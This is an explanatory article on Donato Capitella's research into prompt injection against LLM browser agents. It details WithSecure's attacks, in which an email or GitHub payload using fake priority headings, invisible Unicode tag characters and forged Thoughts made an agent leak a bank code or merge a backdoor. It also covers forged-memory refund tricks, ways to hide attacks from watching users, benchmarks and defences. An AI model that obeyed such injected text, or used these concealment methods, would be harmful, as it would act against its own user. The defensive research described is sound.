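# Donato Capitella on the Security of LLM Browser Agents

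## Capitella's question and how a browser agent works

In 2024, the cybersecurity consultancy WithSecure published an article titled "Should you let ChatGPT control your browser?" Donato Capitella, then one of its consultants, gave a talk with the same title at the DeepSec security conference that November. The question is about browser agents, software that lets a large language model (LLM) read web pages and click, type and navigate in a browser for a user. An LLM generates text in reply to text, and OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known LLM product. Capitella's team found the technology "promising and genuinely exciting", but wanted users to know the risk of trusting an LLM with their browser. They regarded prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions in text that it should only process, as an unsolved problem.

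In the slides for his talk *Should you let ChatGPT control your browser?*, Capitella (2024) introduced himself as "a software engineer turned penetration tester". Penetration testers attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before others do. He became interested in LLMs out of curiosity. In *Threat modeling LLM apps*, a 2024 interview on the Practical AI podcast, he recalled that ChatGPT was little like the machine learning he had studied at university a dozen years earlier, so he built his own neural networks and started a YouTube channel about learning how an LLM works. He began working on LLM security when WithSecure's clients started asking about it. He has since become a principal security consultant at Reversec. A speaker biography from OWASP, a software security foundation, credits him with over 15 years' experience and names him as lead developer of spikee, an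 open-source tool for testing LLM applications.

Most of what Capitella has said about browser agents is in four works. The WithSecure article describes the experiments; it uses "we" throughout, and he listed it in his slides under "Our GenAI Research and Thinking". The slides, dated 22 November 2024, add definitions and a scheme of defences. In the podcast interview, he explains his reasoning more informally. An August 2025 article for Reversec Labs, the company's research blog, covers how to build agents so that an attack can do only limited damage. He told Practical AI that as an engineer he loved agents and considered them the still unfulfilled promise of LLMs, and that as a hacker he wanted to see them everywhere so that he could break every one.

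### Direct and indirect prompt injection

A program that uses an LLM assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model receives at one step. Some of that text is instruction and some is material for the model to work on. Prompt injection happens when the model follows an instruction contained in the material. Capitella took an example from the blog of the developer Simon Willison. An application tells the model to translate a text into French and return the result in a fixed format, but the text contains an instruction to rewrite a sentence in the language of an eighteenth-century pirate. The model replies "Yer system be havin' a hole in the security!" in the requested format, labelled as the translation.

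The example is a direct prompt injection because whoever typed that text was both using the application and attacking it. In an indirect prompt injection, Capitella explained in *Multi-Chain Prompt Injection Attacks*, a third party gets text in front of the model, and the person using the application becomes the victim. His slides give the example of a company that has an LLM read job applications. One applicant writes instructions for the model into their application. The recruiter has typed nothing unusual and may never notice the extra lines.

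Browser agents face the indirect kind above all, since reading pages that other people wrote is most of their work.

### Taxy AI and its loop

Capitella's team used Taxy AI, an open-source agent that runs in the Chrome browser, for their experiments. In a description reprinted in Changelog's *Automate your browser with GPT-4*, its developers called it a research preview built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and warned that many workflows "fail or confuse the agent". In their sample task, a user asked the agent to schedule a team meeting in Google Calendar for 10 a.m. the next day and invite a colleague.

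WithSecure gave two reasons for preferring a prototype to a commercial product. The team believed all such agents shared the weakness and did not want to single out one company. Taxy AI's code is also public, so they could see exactly what text went to the model and what happened to the reply.

Taxy AI is a research preview, but its basic mechanism carries over to finished products. Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, examined eight popular agents and outlined a general loop in which the software describes the current page to the model, receives an action, executes it, then stops or starts again. Taxy AI follows the same loop, but its lack of safeguards is less typical. It never asks the user's permission, whereas some other agents already offered a step-by-step mode when the WithSecure team wrote.

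The loop follows a design that researchers published in 2022 under the name ReAct, short for "Reason + Act". A ReAct agent has a model, a set of tools that the model can call on, and an executor. The executor is ordinary program code. It picks the chosen action out of the model's reply, carries it out and sends back the result. In Taxy AI one cycle goes like this:

1. The executor extracts the page's DOM (Document Object Model), the browser's structured representation of its contents, and concentrates on the elements that matter for interaction, such as buttons and text fields.
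2. It gives each of these elements a number, so that the model can point to one precisely, and shortens the result. Models of the time could take in only a limited amount of text, and longer prompts cost more.
3. It builds the prompt from four parts: a system message with standing instructions, the user's task, a record of past Thoughts and Actions, and the simplified page.
4. The model replies with a Thought, a sentence or so of written reasoning, and an Action.
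5. The executor performs the Action through Chrome's debugger interface, which lets an extension operate a tab.
6. It adds the Thought and the Action to the record, reads the changed page and begins again.

The system message lists four commands the model can use. `click(elementId)` clicks on an element, and `setValue(elementId, value)` puts text into a field. The model calls `finish()` to report that it has completed the task, or `fail()` to report that it cannot. It may retry a failed action once. The executor rejects any reply that lacks the markers around the Thought and the Action. No command opens a web address, so the model moves between pages by clicking.

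WithSecure noted that writing the Thoughts improves the model's reasoning and lets the user follow what the agent is doing. The Thoughts also serve as the model's memory. Each new prompt contains only the currently open page, so the model loses anything it read on an earlier page unless it wrote it in a Thought.

### A shopping task in two cycles

On the podcast, Capitella imagined a user who sends an agent to Amazon to put together a gaming computer. A small part of that job shows how the loop works. Suppose the user has searched a shop for computer memory and asks the agent to add a 32 GB kit to the basket. The wording and numbers below are invented, but the four parts are Taxy AI's.

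| Part of the prompt | Cycle 1: search results | Cycle 2: product page | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | The four commands and the rules for replying | The same | Taxy AI's developers |
| Task | "Add a 32 GB memory kit to my basket" | The same | The user |
| Past Thoughts and Actions | Nothing yet | "The second result fits, so I should open it", `click(31)` | The model |
| Current page | Product names, prices, advertisements | Description, customer reviews, an "Add to basket" button | The shop, sellers, advertisers, customers |

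In the first cycle, the model reads the list of results, replies that the second one fits, and gives the Action `click(31)`. The executor clicks, and the product page loads. In the second cycle, the executor reads the new page and numbers its elements, and the prompt includes a record of the first step. The model replies that it should add the kit to the basket and gives the Action `click(58)`. When the next prompt shows one item in the basket, the model outputs `finish()`.

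Nothing goes wrong here, but in both cycles the page section of the prompt included text written by strangers. In the first cycle it came from sellers and advertisers, and in the second it also came from people who had left reviews. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* addresses much the same exposure. *Mind the Web* (2025) explains that agents feed user comments, forum posts and advertisements to their models along with everything else on a page, so an attacker can attack in plain language without injecting code. Shortening the DOM did not keep such text out of Taxy AI's prompts, since both of WithSecure's attacks arrived through the page.

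The record of past Thoughts is not fully trustworthy either, because the model writes each Thought after reading the page. If the model copies a stranger's sentence into a Thought, that sentence appears in the next prompt even after the agent has left the page. WithSecure's attack on a user's mailbox relied on this.

### Why a browser raises the stakes

When the host of Practical AI asked which LLM was the most secure, Capitella called the question pretty meaningless. He compared the model to a knife. A knife that cuts well can also hurt someone, so the question should be whether the cook is using it safely. For an LLM application, he wanted to know what information the model can access, what an attacker controls, and who the victim would be.

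Capitella reported that his team's tests had often found relatively low security risk in chatbots that had no confidential data and could not take actions. Someone who tricks such a chatbot is usually the only person who sees its strange reply, although an embarrassing screenshot can still reach the press and very long replies can run up costs. The risk rises when the prompt contains confidential information, and rises further when the model has tools. A browser agent can have both, and it routinely reads text written by strangers.

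The agent acts on a page through what Capitella called "two simple actions", clicking and typing. A developer who gives a model a tool for checking the weather knows in advance the worst it can do, but the effect of a click depends on what the agent clicks. The command that puts memory in a shopping basket can also press "Send" in a mailbox or approve a change to a software project, and WithSecure made Taxy AI do the last two. Removing commands would not help much, because a browser agent that can neither click nor type can do very little.

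A browser agent can act as the user on websites where the user is already logged in. Websites commonly recognise a returning user by a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to its requests. The agent's requests carry the same cookie, so the agent needs no password for the user's email, shop or bank, and the website may have no easy way to tell the agent's clicks from the user's.

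Capitella told Practical AI that a page the agent opens while shopping for the gaming computer could contain instructions to forget the shopping, go into the user's mailbox and hand over a two-factor authentication code, the one-time code that a service sends to confirm a login. He saw "no easy way of stopping the LLM from doing that". Taxy AI's commands don't let the model open the mailbox by typing its address into the browser, so it would need a link to click. An attacker who controls the whole page can supply that link, but one who can only post a review may not be able to if the shop strips links out.

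According to WithSecure, giving an LLM a browser enlarges the attack surface, meaning the places where an attacker can get something in, and also gives the model a great deal of privilege. The trouble comes from the combination. A program that reads the whole web but can only write summaries may mislead its user, but it cannot send the user's email. If a program can operate a bank account but reads only its owner's typed requests, a stranger has few ways to attack it. A browser agent both reads the web and can act on the user's accounts. This fits Capitella's rule of thumb, given in an interview with DeepSec (2024), that the impact of prompt injection grows with the power people give to the model.

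How much power the agent has depends on where it runs. The argument applies in full to an agent in the user's everyday browser, with all its open sessions. Some products are more isolated. Ukani and colleagues found that Browser Use, for example, opens Chrome with a separate profile, without the user's browsing history or saved passwords. But this isolation is limited, because many agents also connect to their users' email, calendars and other accounts to be useful.

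## How text on a page took over the agent

In one of WithSecure's two demonstrations, a user asked Taxy AI to read their new emails. In the other, a user who maintained a software project asked for a review of its open bug reports. Both times, the agent opened a page containing an attacker's text, abandoned the user's task and used the user's account to do what the attacker wanted.

### The mailbox attack

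The attacker wants a secret bank code that is somewhere in the user's mailbox. They cannot get into the mailbox, but the attack only requires sending it a message, which anyone who knows the email address can do. The user loads their email in the browser and asks the agent to open and summarise the new messages.

The payload, the text meant to redirect the agent, is the body of the attacker's email. It enters the prompt after the agent opens that email and the executor reads the page for the next cycle. The model now has both the user's task and the attacker's, and it follows the attacker's. Without the user's consent, it searches the mailbox for the code, starts a new message to the attacker's address, puts the code in the subject line and clicks "Send".

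WithSecure's payload was fewer than 200 words of plain English. Rows of asterisks and a heading presented it as an important new task from the user. Capitella's slides list a very similar heading among jailbreaks, his term for language patterns that get a model past its restrictions. WithSecure then claimed that the user had given this task high priority and wanted the previous one ignored, which told the model which task to follow. After that came the goal, the order of work (find the code, and only then write the email), and directions for operating the email program, down to the names of the buttons. The payload twice told the agent to click on the subject field before filling it in, which suggests that the agent had trouble with that step in earlier attempts.

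The rest of the payload kept the attacker's task in the prompt as the agent moved from page to page. The attacker's email drops out of the prompt when the agent leaves it to look for the code, but the user's request stays. The agent would probably have gone back to summarising emails if the payload hadn't told the model to repeat the new instructions in full in every Thought.

| Stage of the attack | Current page in the prompt | Where the attacker's task appears |
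|---|---|---|
| The agent starts on the user's task | List of emails | Nowhere yet |
| It opens the attacker's email | The attacker's email | In the page |
| It searches for the code | Other emails | In past Thoughts |
| It writes to the attacker | New message form | In past Thoughts |

Copying the instructions from a stranger's email into the record of past Thoughts also makes them look like the agent's own reasoning. ReAct agents are also vulnerable to the "foot-in-the-door" attack, named after the sales technique of opening with a small request. In *Breaking ReAct Agents* (2024), the attack raised the success rate of ordinary indirect injection by up to 44%.

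### The GitHub attack

GitHub is a website where programmers store and develop software. People report bugs by opening an "issue" and propose changes to the code by submitting a "pull request". On a public project, strangers can usually do both, but only someone with the right permissions can merge a pull request, which adds the change to the software. The attacker wants to add a backdoor to the project, code that gives them a secret way in. They submit a pull request containing it and also open an issue.

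The user, who has permission to merge, asks the agent to review the open issues and make recommendations. The attack then takes three steps:

1. The agent opens the attacker's issue, and the first payload enters the prompt. According to this text, the user now wants a pull request merged because of a critical bug, and the agent should click on a link to it.
2. The agent clicks on the link. The issue drops out of the prompt, and the pull request, with a second payload in its description, takes its place.
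3. Following the second payload, the agent clicks "Merge pull request" and then "Confirm merge". The backdoor is now in the project.

WithSecure hid the payload in the issue inside a fake stack trace, the long technical listing that a program prints when it crashes. The text was visible, but few people read such listings line by line. For the pull request, the team wrote the payload in Unicode tag characters, which software normally does not display but which still reach the model as text. Developers can filter these characters out.

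The attack needed two stages because the merge button is on the pull request's page, and the user had asked only about issues, so the agent had no reason to go there. The issue page therefore had to give it a link to click. Once the agent followed the link, it could no longer see the text that had sent it there. The attacker could have had the agent carry the instructions in its Thoughts, as in the mailbox attack, but the attacker controlled both pages and could put new instructions on the second.

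The hidden text also put a lot of pressure on the model. It claimed that the user couldn't do the merge, that someone had already checked the code and found it safe, and that people would be hurt if the agent stopped before confirming. It ended with a forged Thought in which the agent had already decided to go ahead.

The mailbox attack breaches confidentiality because the attacker learns something the user meant to keep private. The GitHub attack damages integrity because it changes software that other people trust, and everyone who later installs it may be exposed. Neither attack used a stolen password or a bug in the browser, the email service or GitHub. The websites correctly carried out valid requests from a logged-in user's browser.

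### The confused deputy

Capitella had already broken a ReAct agent in 2023, in an article for WithSecure Labs called *Synthetic Recollections*. *Prompt injections could confuse AI-powered agents* (Pilkey, 2023) summarised the work for a general audience. Capitella used GPT-4 to build a customer service chatbot for an imaginary online bookshop. It could look up a customer's orders, check the date, read the refund policy and pay refunds. The policy allowed a refund only if the order was more than two weeks old and had not shipped. When a customer asked for a refund on a copy of *The Great Gatsby* ordered one week earlier, the chatbot checked these conditions and correctly refused. It also usually rejected a false date if the customer simply stated one.

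The agent did much worse when Capitella forged its memory. He typed the same request again and added a fake record of the agent's own work: a Thought that called for the current date, and a result that gave a date in late November instead of early October. The agent skipped the real check, as if it had already looked up the date. In another test, he forged the list of orders so that a $7.99 copy of *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which the shop had already delivered, appeared as an unshipped book costing $7,000.99. The agent refunded the larger sum.

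He also found a method that required no false facts. He asked the model to repeat a Thought containing a command to refund $10,000.99. An executor runs any action in the model's output, even if the model was only repeating it. GPT-4 refused when he used this trick to request another customer's orders, but complied once he disguised the customer number as an order number.

WithSecure Labs called the chatbot a "confused deputy", an established computer security term for a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. A customer cannot pay themselves a refund, but the chatbot can. Similarly, the stranger on GitHub cannot merge the backdoor, but an agent working in the maintainer's browser can. GitHub can check whether the account has permission to merge, but not whether its owner wanted to.

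In the bookshop tests, the attacker was the customer typing to the chatbot, and the victim was the shop. WithSecure Labs noted that an attacker could also put such text in a book review for the agent to fetch. The browser demonstrations used this indirect method, and the victim was the agent's own user. The hidden GitHub payload ended with a forged Thought, a trick also used in the bookshop tests.

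### What a watching user could see

WithSecure said that neither attack was covert. A user watching the screen would probably notice the agent writing to an unknown address when it should be summarising emails, or pressing the merge button in the middle of a review. LLMs were slow enough at the time that the user might have been able to step in. Taxy AI also displays its Thoughts and keeps them as a log. The mailbox payload made the model write out the attacker's plan at every step, so the log would show the plan. Even a user who read it afterwards could have asked the bank for a new code.

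Both GitHub payloads tried to prevent this by telling the model to write only "Processing" as its Thought. This can hinder the attack itself, because Taxy AI has no other memory. WithSecure found that in attacks with more than one action, an agent with empty Thoughts gets lost and is likely to get stuck in a loop. Capitella's team expected attacks to be harder to notice in agents whose memory the user cannot see. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) later studied malicious instructions in files that agents keep from one session to the next.

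The protection this visibility gives depends on whether anyone is watching. People hand their inbox to an agent so they can do something else, and a user who looks up a few seconds after the agent clicks "Send" is too late to keep the code secret. A merge is easier to undo, provided someone notices it before the backdoor reaches the project's users.

### How much the demonstrations prove

In the demonstrations, an agent that could read pages and click on things gave away a secret and approved malicious code because of text written by a stranger. This shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would happen, since WithSecure did not report how many attempts failed. It also did not name the model it used, compare models or test a defence. Taxy AI was a research preview that its own developers described as easily confused. A more robust product might resist the same text, although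 an easily confused agent can also fail to carry out an attack, just as it can get a calendar entry wrong.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. The team knew which agent and which email program the victim used, and the user's request led the agent straight to the payload. A real attacker would have to guess some of this. But an attacker can easily send the same email to thousands of people, so an attack that usually fails can still be worth trying.

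Later experiments show roughly how often agents obey such text. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark in which GPT-4, set up as a ReAct agent, followed planted instructions in 24% of trials across 1,054 test cases. Rashidi tested whether it matters how early the agent meets the text. He wrote 20 office tasks, such as checking a calendar or summarising a report, and planted instructions in the result of one of the agent's first five steps. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

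| Step with the planted text | Trials in which the agent got that far (of 20) | Trials in which it obeyed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the drop after the first step happened because the agent finished before it reached the text. For example, when asked about the week's meetings, it answered from the calendar and never opened the contact list that contained the payload. Agents that did reach the text also obeyed it less often at later steps, but the evidence is weak because there were seven or fewer cases per step. The zeros at steps 4 and 5 mean little because Rashidi designed every task to take three steps.

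Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in 2025, never followed the payload at any step. In 9 of the 20 trials with the payload at step 1, the model used no tools and so never received the text. In the other 11, it received the text but did not follow it. Rashidi warns against reading a low attack success rate as high security when the model is doing less of the work.

He also varied the wording of the payload for GPT-4o-mini at step 1. A plain request succeeded in 5 of 20 trials, an urgent order claiming authority in 12, and a text assigning the agent a new role in 15. The samples are too small to show that these differences are real. But the plain request did sometimes work, so an attacker may not need the asterisks and claims of high priority that WithSecure used.

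Rashidi used simulated tools and no browser, so his percentages do not carry over directly to an agent like Taxy AI, but the reason for the decline is more useful. A payload at a later step is less dangerous if the agent can finish its task without seeing it. In the mailbox attack, the agent had to see the payload because the user had asked it to read the new emails and the payload was in one of them. Similarly, in three of Rashidi's four file tasks, the attack succeeded at the second step, where the agent generally had to open a document to do its job. The GitHub attack is harder to compare because Rashidi planted only one payload in each trial. In that attack, the first payload sent the agent to a second one, on a page that the user's task did not require.

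## Why the flaw is hard to remove, and what Capitella recommends

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases. Many websites use databases that take commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL where the site expects ordinary text. Suppose a shop looks up orders by surname and pastes whatever the visitor types into the command. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation marks early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everyone's orders.

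Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, also called a prepared statement, which Capitella told Practical AI "solves the problem". The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database works out the command's structure before anything fills the blank. It then treats whatever the visitor types as a surname, even if the text looks like SQL.

WithSecure explained that this works because SQL has a grammar, which lets software separate the command from the data. An LLM's input has no such separation. The model receives the system message, the user's task and the web page as one stretch of natural language, and only its training inclines it to obey some parts and not others. A developer can put markers around the page and tell the model not to obey anything between them, but the markers and the warning are just more text. An attacker can write markers too,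 as the mailbox payload did with its asterisks and heading. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

### The argument from size

Capitella also had an argument from arithmetic. An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Taking GPT-4 as his example, he assumed a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and room for 100,000 of them in one text. Any token can go in any position, so the number of possible texts is

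50,000^100,000 = 10^(100,000 × log₁₀ 50,000) ≈ 10^469,897.

Capitella called the roughly 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements of a Rubik's cube "a drop in the sea" compared with the number of possible inputs to an LLM. Developers teach models how to behave with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The rated examples cover a tiny part of the input space, and Capitella's slides show the rest as a "large unexplored space available to attackers".

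He concluded that aligning current LLMs would take a method that covers almost the whole space. "It looks intractable to me," he told Practical AI. He said he disliked this conclusion and hoped a later guest would prove him wrong.

The count shows that no one can train a model on every text, but not that a model must fail on texts it hasn't seen. Nearly all of the 10^469,897 texts are gibberish, and a model can translate a sentence nobody has written before because it has learned something more general than its examples. It might likewise learn not to obey instructions in emails, including emails unlike any in its training. This is hard because a rule that holds for almost every ordinary email can still have exceptions, and an attacker, who chooses the text, only has to find one.

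Experiments suggest that the number of possible texts does not determine how often attacks succeed. In *Heads of Security* (2026), the strongest attacker succeeded 99% of the time against an undefended Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The rate was 82% against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model with an earlier defence, and 1% against a new defence that changes the model's attention, the mechanism through which earlier text influences what the model writes next. The number of possible texts was astronomically large in all three cases. A future attacker may still succeed more often against the new defence.

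*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in a model that represents instructions and data in the same way and has no enforced separation between them. This conclusion is stronger than Capitella's, and it does not rely on counting texts. The proof leaves open how rare successful attacks can become and whether a different architecture could avoid the problem.

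### Four recommendations

The simplest of WithSecure's four recommendations is to restrict the characters that reach the model. A filter that removes Unicode tag characters would have deleted the invisible payload in the GitHub attack, but not the two payloads written in visible text. WithSecure recommended the filter because it makes attacks harder to hide, but said it does not solve prompt injection.

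The team called human approval the "gold standard". The agent asks the user before every action, so the user can stop it from sending a bank code to a stranger. WithSecure noted that OpenAI already relied on approval to secure the actions of its GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT. Approval works even after an attacker has taken over the model, provided the model cannot approve its own actions.

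Approval also takes a lot of the user's attention. The mailbox payload called for five actions to write and send one short email. A user who must approve all five, for every email, may soon stop reading the requests. In his slides, Capitella required approval only for sensitive actions. In his August 2025 article for Reversec Labs, he warned of "confirmation fatigue" and advised developers to group requests and summarise each proposed action clearly.

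Even an attentive user can approve an email that leaks confidential data. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that an agent could hide the data using characters that the screen does not display, so the email would look normal.

WithSecure's third recommendation was to use two layers of detection to catch injections before they reach the model. First, a similarity search compares incoming text with a database of known attacks. It uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so it can recognise reworded attacks. A classifier, a smaller model trained to spot injections, then checks for attacks the search missed. Both layers are probabilistic, and WithSecure acknowledged that some attacks would get through.

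Capitella guessed on Practical AI that detection would stop "80% of the attacks, maybe". If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent ten different emails would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. He therefore wanted applications to count the alerts and suspend any account that kept triggering them. Suspension suits a chatbot, where the attacker is the person typing. In an indirect attack, the suspended account would be the victim's, and the attacker could send the next email from a new address.

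He also suggested checks that don't need AI, such as looking at the reputation of an email's sender or a page's web domain. These would help against an obviously malicious site, but not against a hostile review on a well-known shop, because the shop's domain is reputable.

The last recommendation was to support research into separating instructions from data. WithSecure's example was *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced BIPIA, the first benchmark for indirect prompt injection. In its tests, defences that changed only the prompt reduced the number of successful attacks. Training the model further on examples of attacks worked much better and barely affected its ordinary answers.

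BIPIA is now mainly of historical interest. Early tests used fixed attack templates, and *SecOPD* (2026) explains that these overestimated a defence's robustness because real attackers adapt their text to the defence. BIPIA also found in 2023 that more capable models were more vulnerable, and Capitella said much the same on the podcast in 2024. But by 2026, according to *Heads of Security*, the leading models had become substantially harder to attack, although adaptive attacks still succeeded against them.

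### Treating the model as untrusted

In the 2024 talk, Capitella put these defences into a wider scheme he called a security canvas. It starts from the rule that developers should treat the LLM itself as untrusted. He compared its output to an email from an unknown address asking for money. It should be checked before anyone acts on it, because the model may be wrong or under an attacker's control.

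Two further rules are to validate the model's output and its input. Capitella told Practical AI that the output checks matter most, and gave the example of a chatbot that can display images. An attacker can make the model write an image link whose address contains the user's private data. When the browser tries to load the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server. An application can prevent this by removing links that are not on an approved list, even if it never detects the injection.

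Output checks are harder for a browser agent because a useful check has to determine what the agent is about to click and whether the click serves the user's task.

The canvas also recommends least privilege, giving the model only the access it needs. An email summariser could be allowed to read messages but not send them, so the mailbox attack would fail at its last step. This is easy when a developer gives the model separate tools for reading and sending, but an agent in a logged-in browser has the user's whole session and can do both.

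Capitella's slides also introduced an early version of spikee, then called SPIKE. He found existing test suites too large and general for a penetration test of one application. SPIKE used a small set of attacks that a tester could adapt, with goals such as stealing data or calling a tool without permission. It checked the output for fixed strings to see whether an attack had worked, so it did not need a second LLM as a judge. A tester could use it to test a model, a filter or a complete application.

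### Limiting what the agent can do

In an August 2025 article, Capitella put more emphasis on asking which agents developers could build securely with a model that an attacker might take over. He did not expect anyone to solve prompt injection inside the model soon. He still regarded filters, careful prompts and extra training as useful, but he wrote that attackers could get past them in most cases, and that spikee included many techniques for doing so.

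He took his answer from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who had published six design patterns that June. The patterns share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. Capitella explained the patterns and wrote a small working application for each.

The plan-then-execute pattern shows how this would change the mailbox attack. The user asks for a summary of new emails. Before the agent reads any of them, the model writes a plan from the user's request alone:

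1. List the unread emails.
2. Read each one.
3. Write a summary.
4. Show the summary to the user.

Ordinary program code, which Capitella calls the orchestrator, then restricts the agent to this plan. At step 2 the model reads the attacker's email and may well follow its instructions. But if it issues a request to send a message, the orchestrator finds no "send" in the plan and stops, so the attacker cannot get the bank code by email even after taking over the model.

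The attacker can still corrupt the summary, for example by making it leave out an important message or include a false request from the bank to ring a certain number. If the summary can contain images, the attacker could also try the image-link trick, so the application still needs to check the output.

The protection is weaker when the task involves sending something. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to email the day's schedule to their boss. The plan fixes the recipient, so a malicious calendar entry cannot redirect the email, but it can change its contents. If the user asks for a reply to the attacker's message, the plan already includes sending an email to the attacker, and a hidden instruction could make the assistant put confidential information in it.

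The other five patterns are the action selector, which only picks from a list of approved actions; map-reduce, which processes each document in isolation; the dual LLM, which keeps the model that reads untrusted text away from the tools; code-then-execute, which replaces the plan with a complete program; and context minimisation, which removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer.

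All six make an agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought it unlikely that a general-purpose agent could offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and recommended building agents for particular applications. In his article, Capitella drew the same contrast between specialised agents and those with full browser access.

### Why browsing fits a fixed plan badly

A plan written in advance can name a tool such as "send", but it cannot include `click(31)`, because Taxy AI numbers a page's elements only after the page loads. When it writes the plan, the agent also doesn't know what the shop's search will return or whether a pop-up will cover the results.

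A looser plan could allow the agent to click on something at that point, but this gives little protection. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) explain in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* that a click in the same place can open a product, buy it or delete something, depending on the page. The orchestrator would register an approved click in each case.

One solution is to plan for many possible pages. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had one model write a plan with branches for different situations, such as a cookie notice appearing. A separate model looked at the screen and reported which branch applied. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for agents with named tools such as "send email". The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks. Text on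 the screen could not add an action to the plan, but false information could still make the agent follow the wrong branch.

Piet and colleagues would instead replace clicks with named operations for each website, such as "search products" or "add to basket". They examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built on copies of typical websites. They judged that a program written in advance could carry out all of them if every site had a complete and trustworthy set of operations. In practice, the built-in interface for the benchmark's discussion forum covered only a third of the forum tasks.

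Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such an agent, Baya, in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*. Baya writes a complete program before it sees the live website. They compared it with two ReAct agents, one of which could use the same kind of named operations.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attack success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds |
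| ReAct with named operations and a browser | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds |
| ReAct with a browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds |

Named operations alone did not stop the attacks, because the ReAct agent still chose its next step after reading untrusted text. Baya avoided this by following a fixed program, and it completed more tasks, so a fixed program doesn't have to make an agent less useful. But the team had to build the operations for each site by hand. That is feasible for a company whose agent works on a few known websites, but much less feasible for an agent that users expect to work on any site.

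For some requests, an agent can't follow a fixed plan even on a familiar site. If a user asks it to read their emails and complete all the action items, separating instructions from data can't help much, because the agent has to take instructions from the emails.

For such tasks, developers have to rely on approval, restricted access and imperfect filters. In *Every Guardrail Everywhere All at Once* (2026), a talk for the BSides Luxembourg security conference in May, Capitella argued that guardrails based on prompts tend to fail against determined attackers. He recommended combining them with controls in the application and with ways to detect and respond to attacks in progress. He also advised developers to test the whole application, because one model call often passes its output to the next, and that output can include an attacker's text.

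## How the warning holds up against commercial browser agents

Taxy AI was an easy target because it had no approval step and no filter. Companies have since released browser agents that ask for approval and have filters, controls over which websites they may use, and models trained to resist injection. The evidence on whether Capitella's warning applies to these products comes from their developers and from security researchers other than him.

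Most of that evidence concerns three products. ChatGPT Atlas was a web browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025, with an agent mode that could click and type for the user. Comet is a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Claude in Chrome, which Anthropic first previewed in August 2025, is an extension that lets Claude models operate Google's Chrome browser.

### OpenAI's case for Atlas

According to the OpenAI help page that Willison (2026) quotes, Atlas's agent could not run code in the browser, install extensions or use saved passwords. Users could also run it logged out, in which case it needed specific approval to enter any of their accounts.

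OpenAI also tried to make the model harder to fool. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train an LLM to attack the agent. The attacking model could try a payload in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the payload before settling on it. Outsiders cannot see that reasoning, so OpenAI hoped to find attacks first. It then trained the agent against the attacks that worked and released the new version to all Atlas users.

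One attack that OpenAI found in its testing closely resembles WithSecure's mailbox demonstration. A malicious email sits in the user's inbox, and the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent reads the email and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. Finding the attack was a success for the testing, as OpenAI said, but it also showed that a commercial agent was vulnerable to the same kind of text as a research preview.

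OpenAI gave no attack success rate. Like Capitella, it doesn't expect a complete fix: it compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It claims that constant testing and retraining can make attacks rarer and more expensive.

### Anthropic's success rates

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser extension, and they have fallen quickly. In August 2025, it ran 123 test cases against the extension in a mode that acts without asking the user. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them, but these figures are now out of date.

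In November 2025, Anthropic tested newer models against an adaptive attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of these models, followed 8.0% of the attacks. The newest safeguards reduced this to 1.4%. These rates are shares of all attempts, so an environment where the attacker failed 99 times and then succeeded would show a rate of 1%.

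A test of Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported in early 2026 shows more clearly how much extra attempts help an attacker. The model was operating software through a graphical interface, which is similar to browsing but not the same. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 20 attempts would have been enough for a 98% success rate. Attacks therefore kept failing in some situations while succeeding in others, so extra attempts helped less than independent odds would predict, but they still greatly increased the chance of success.

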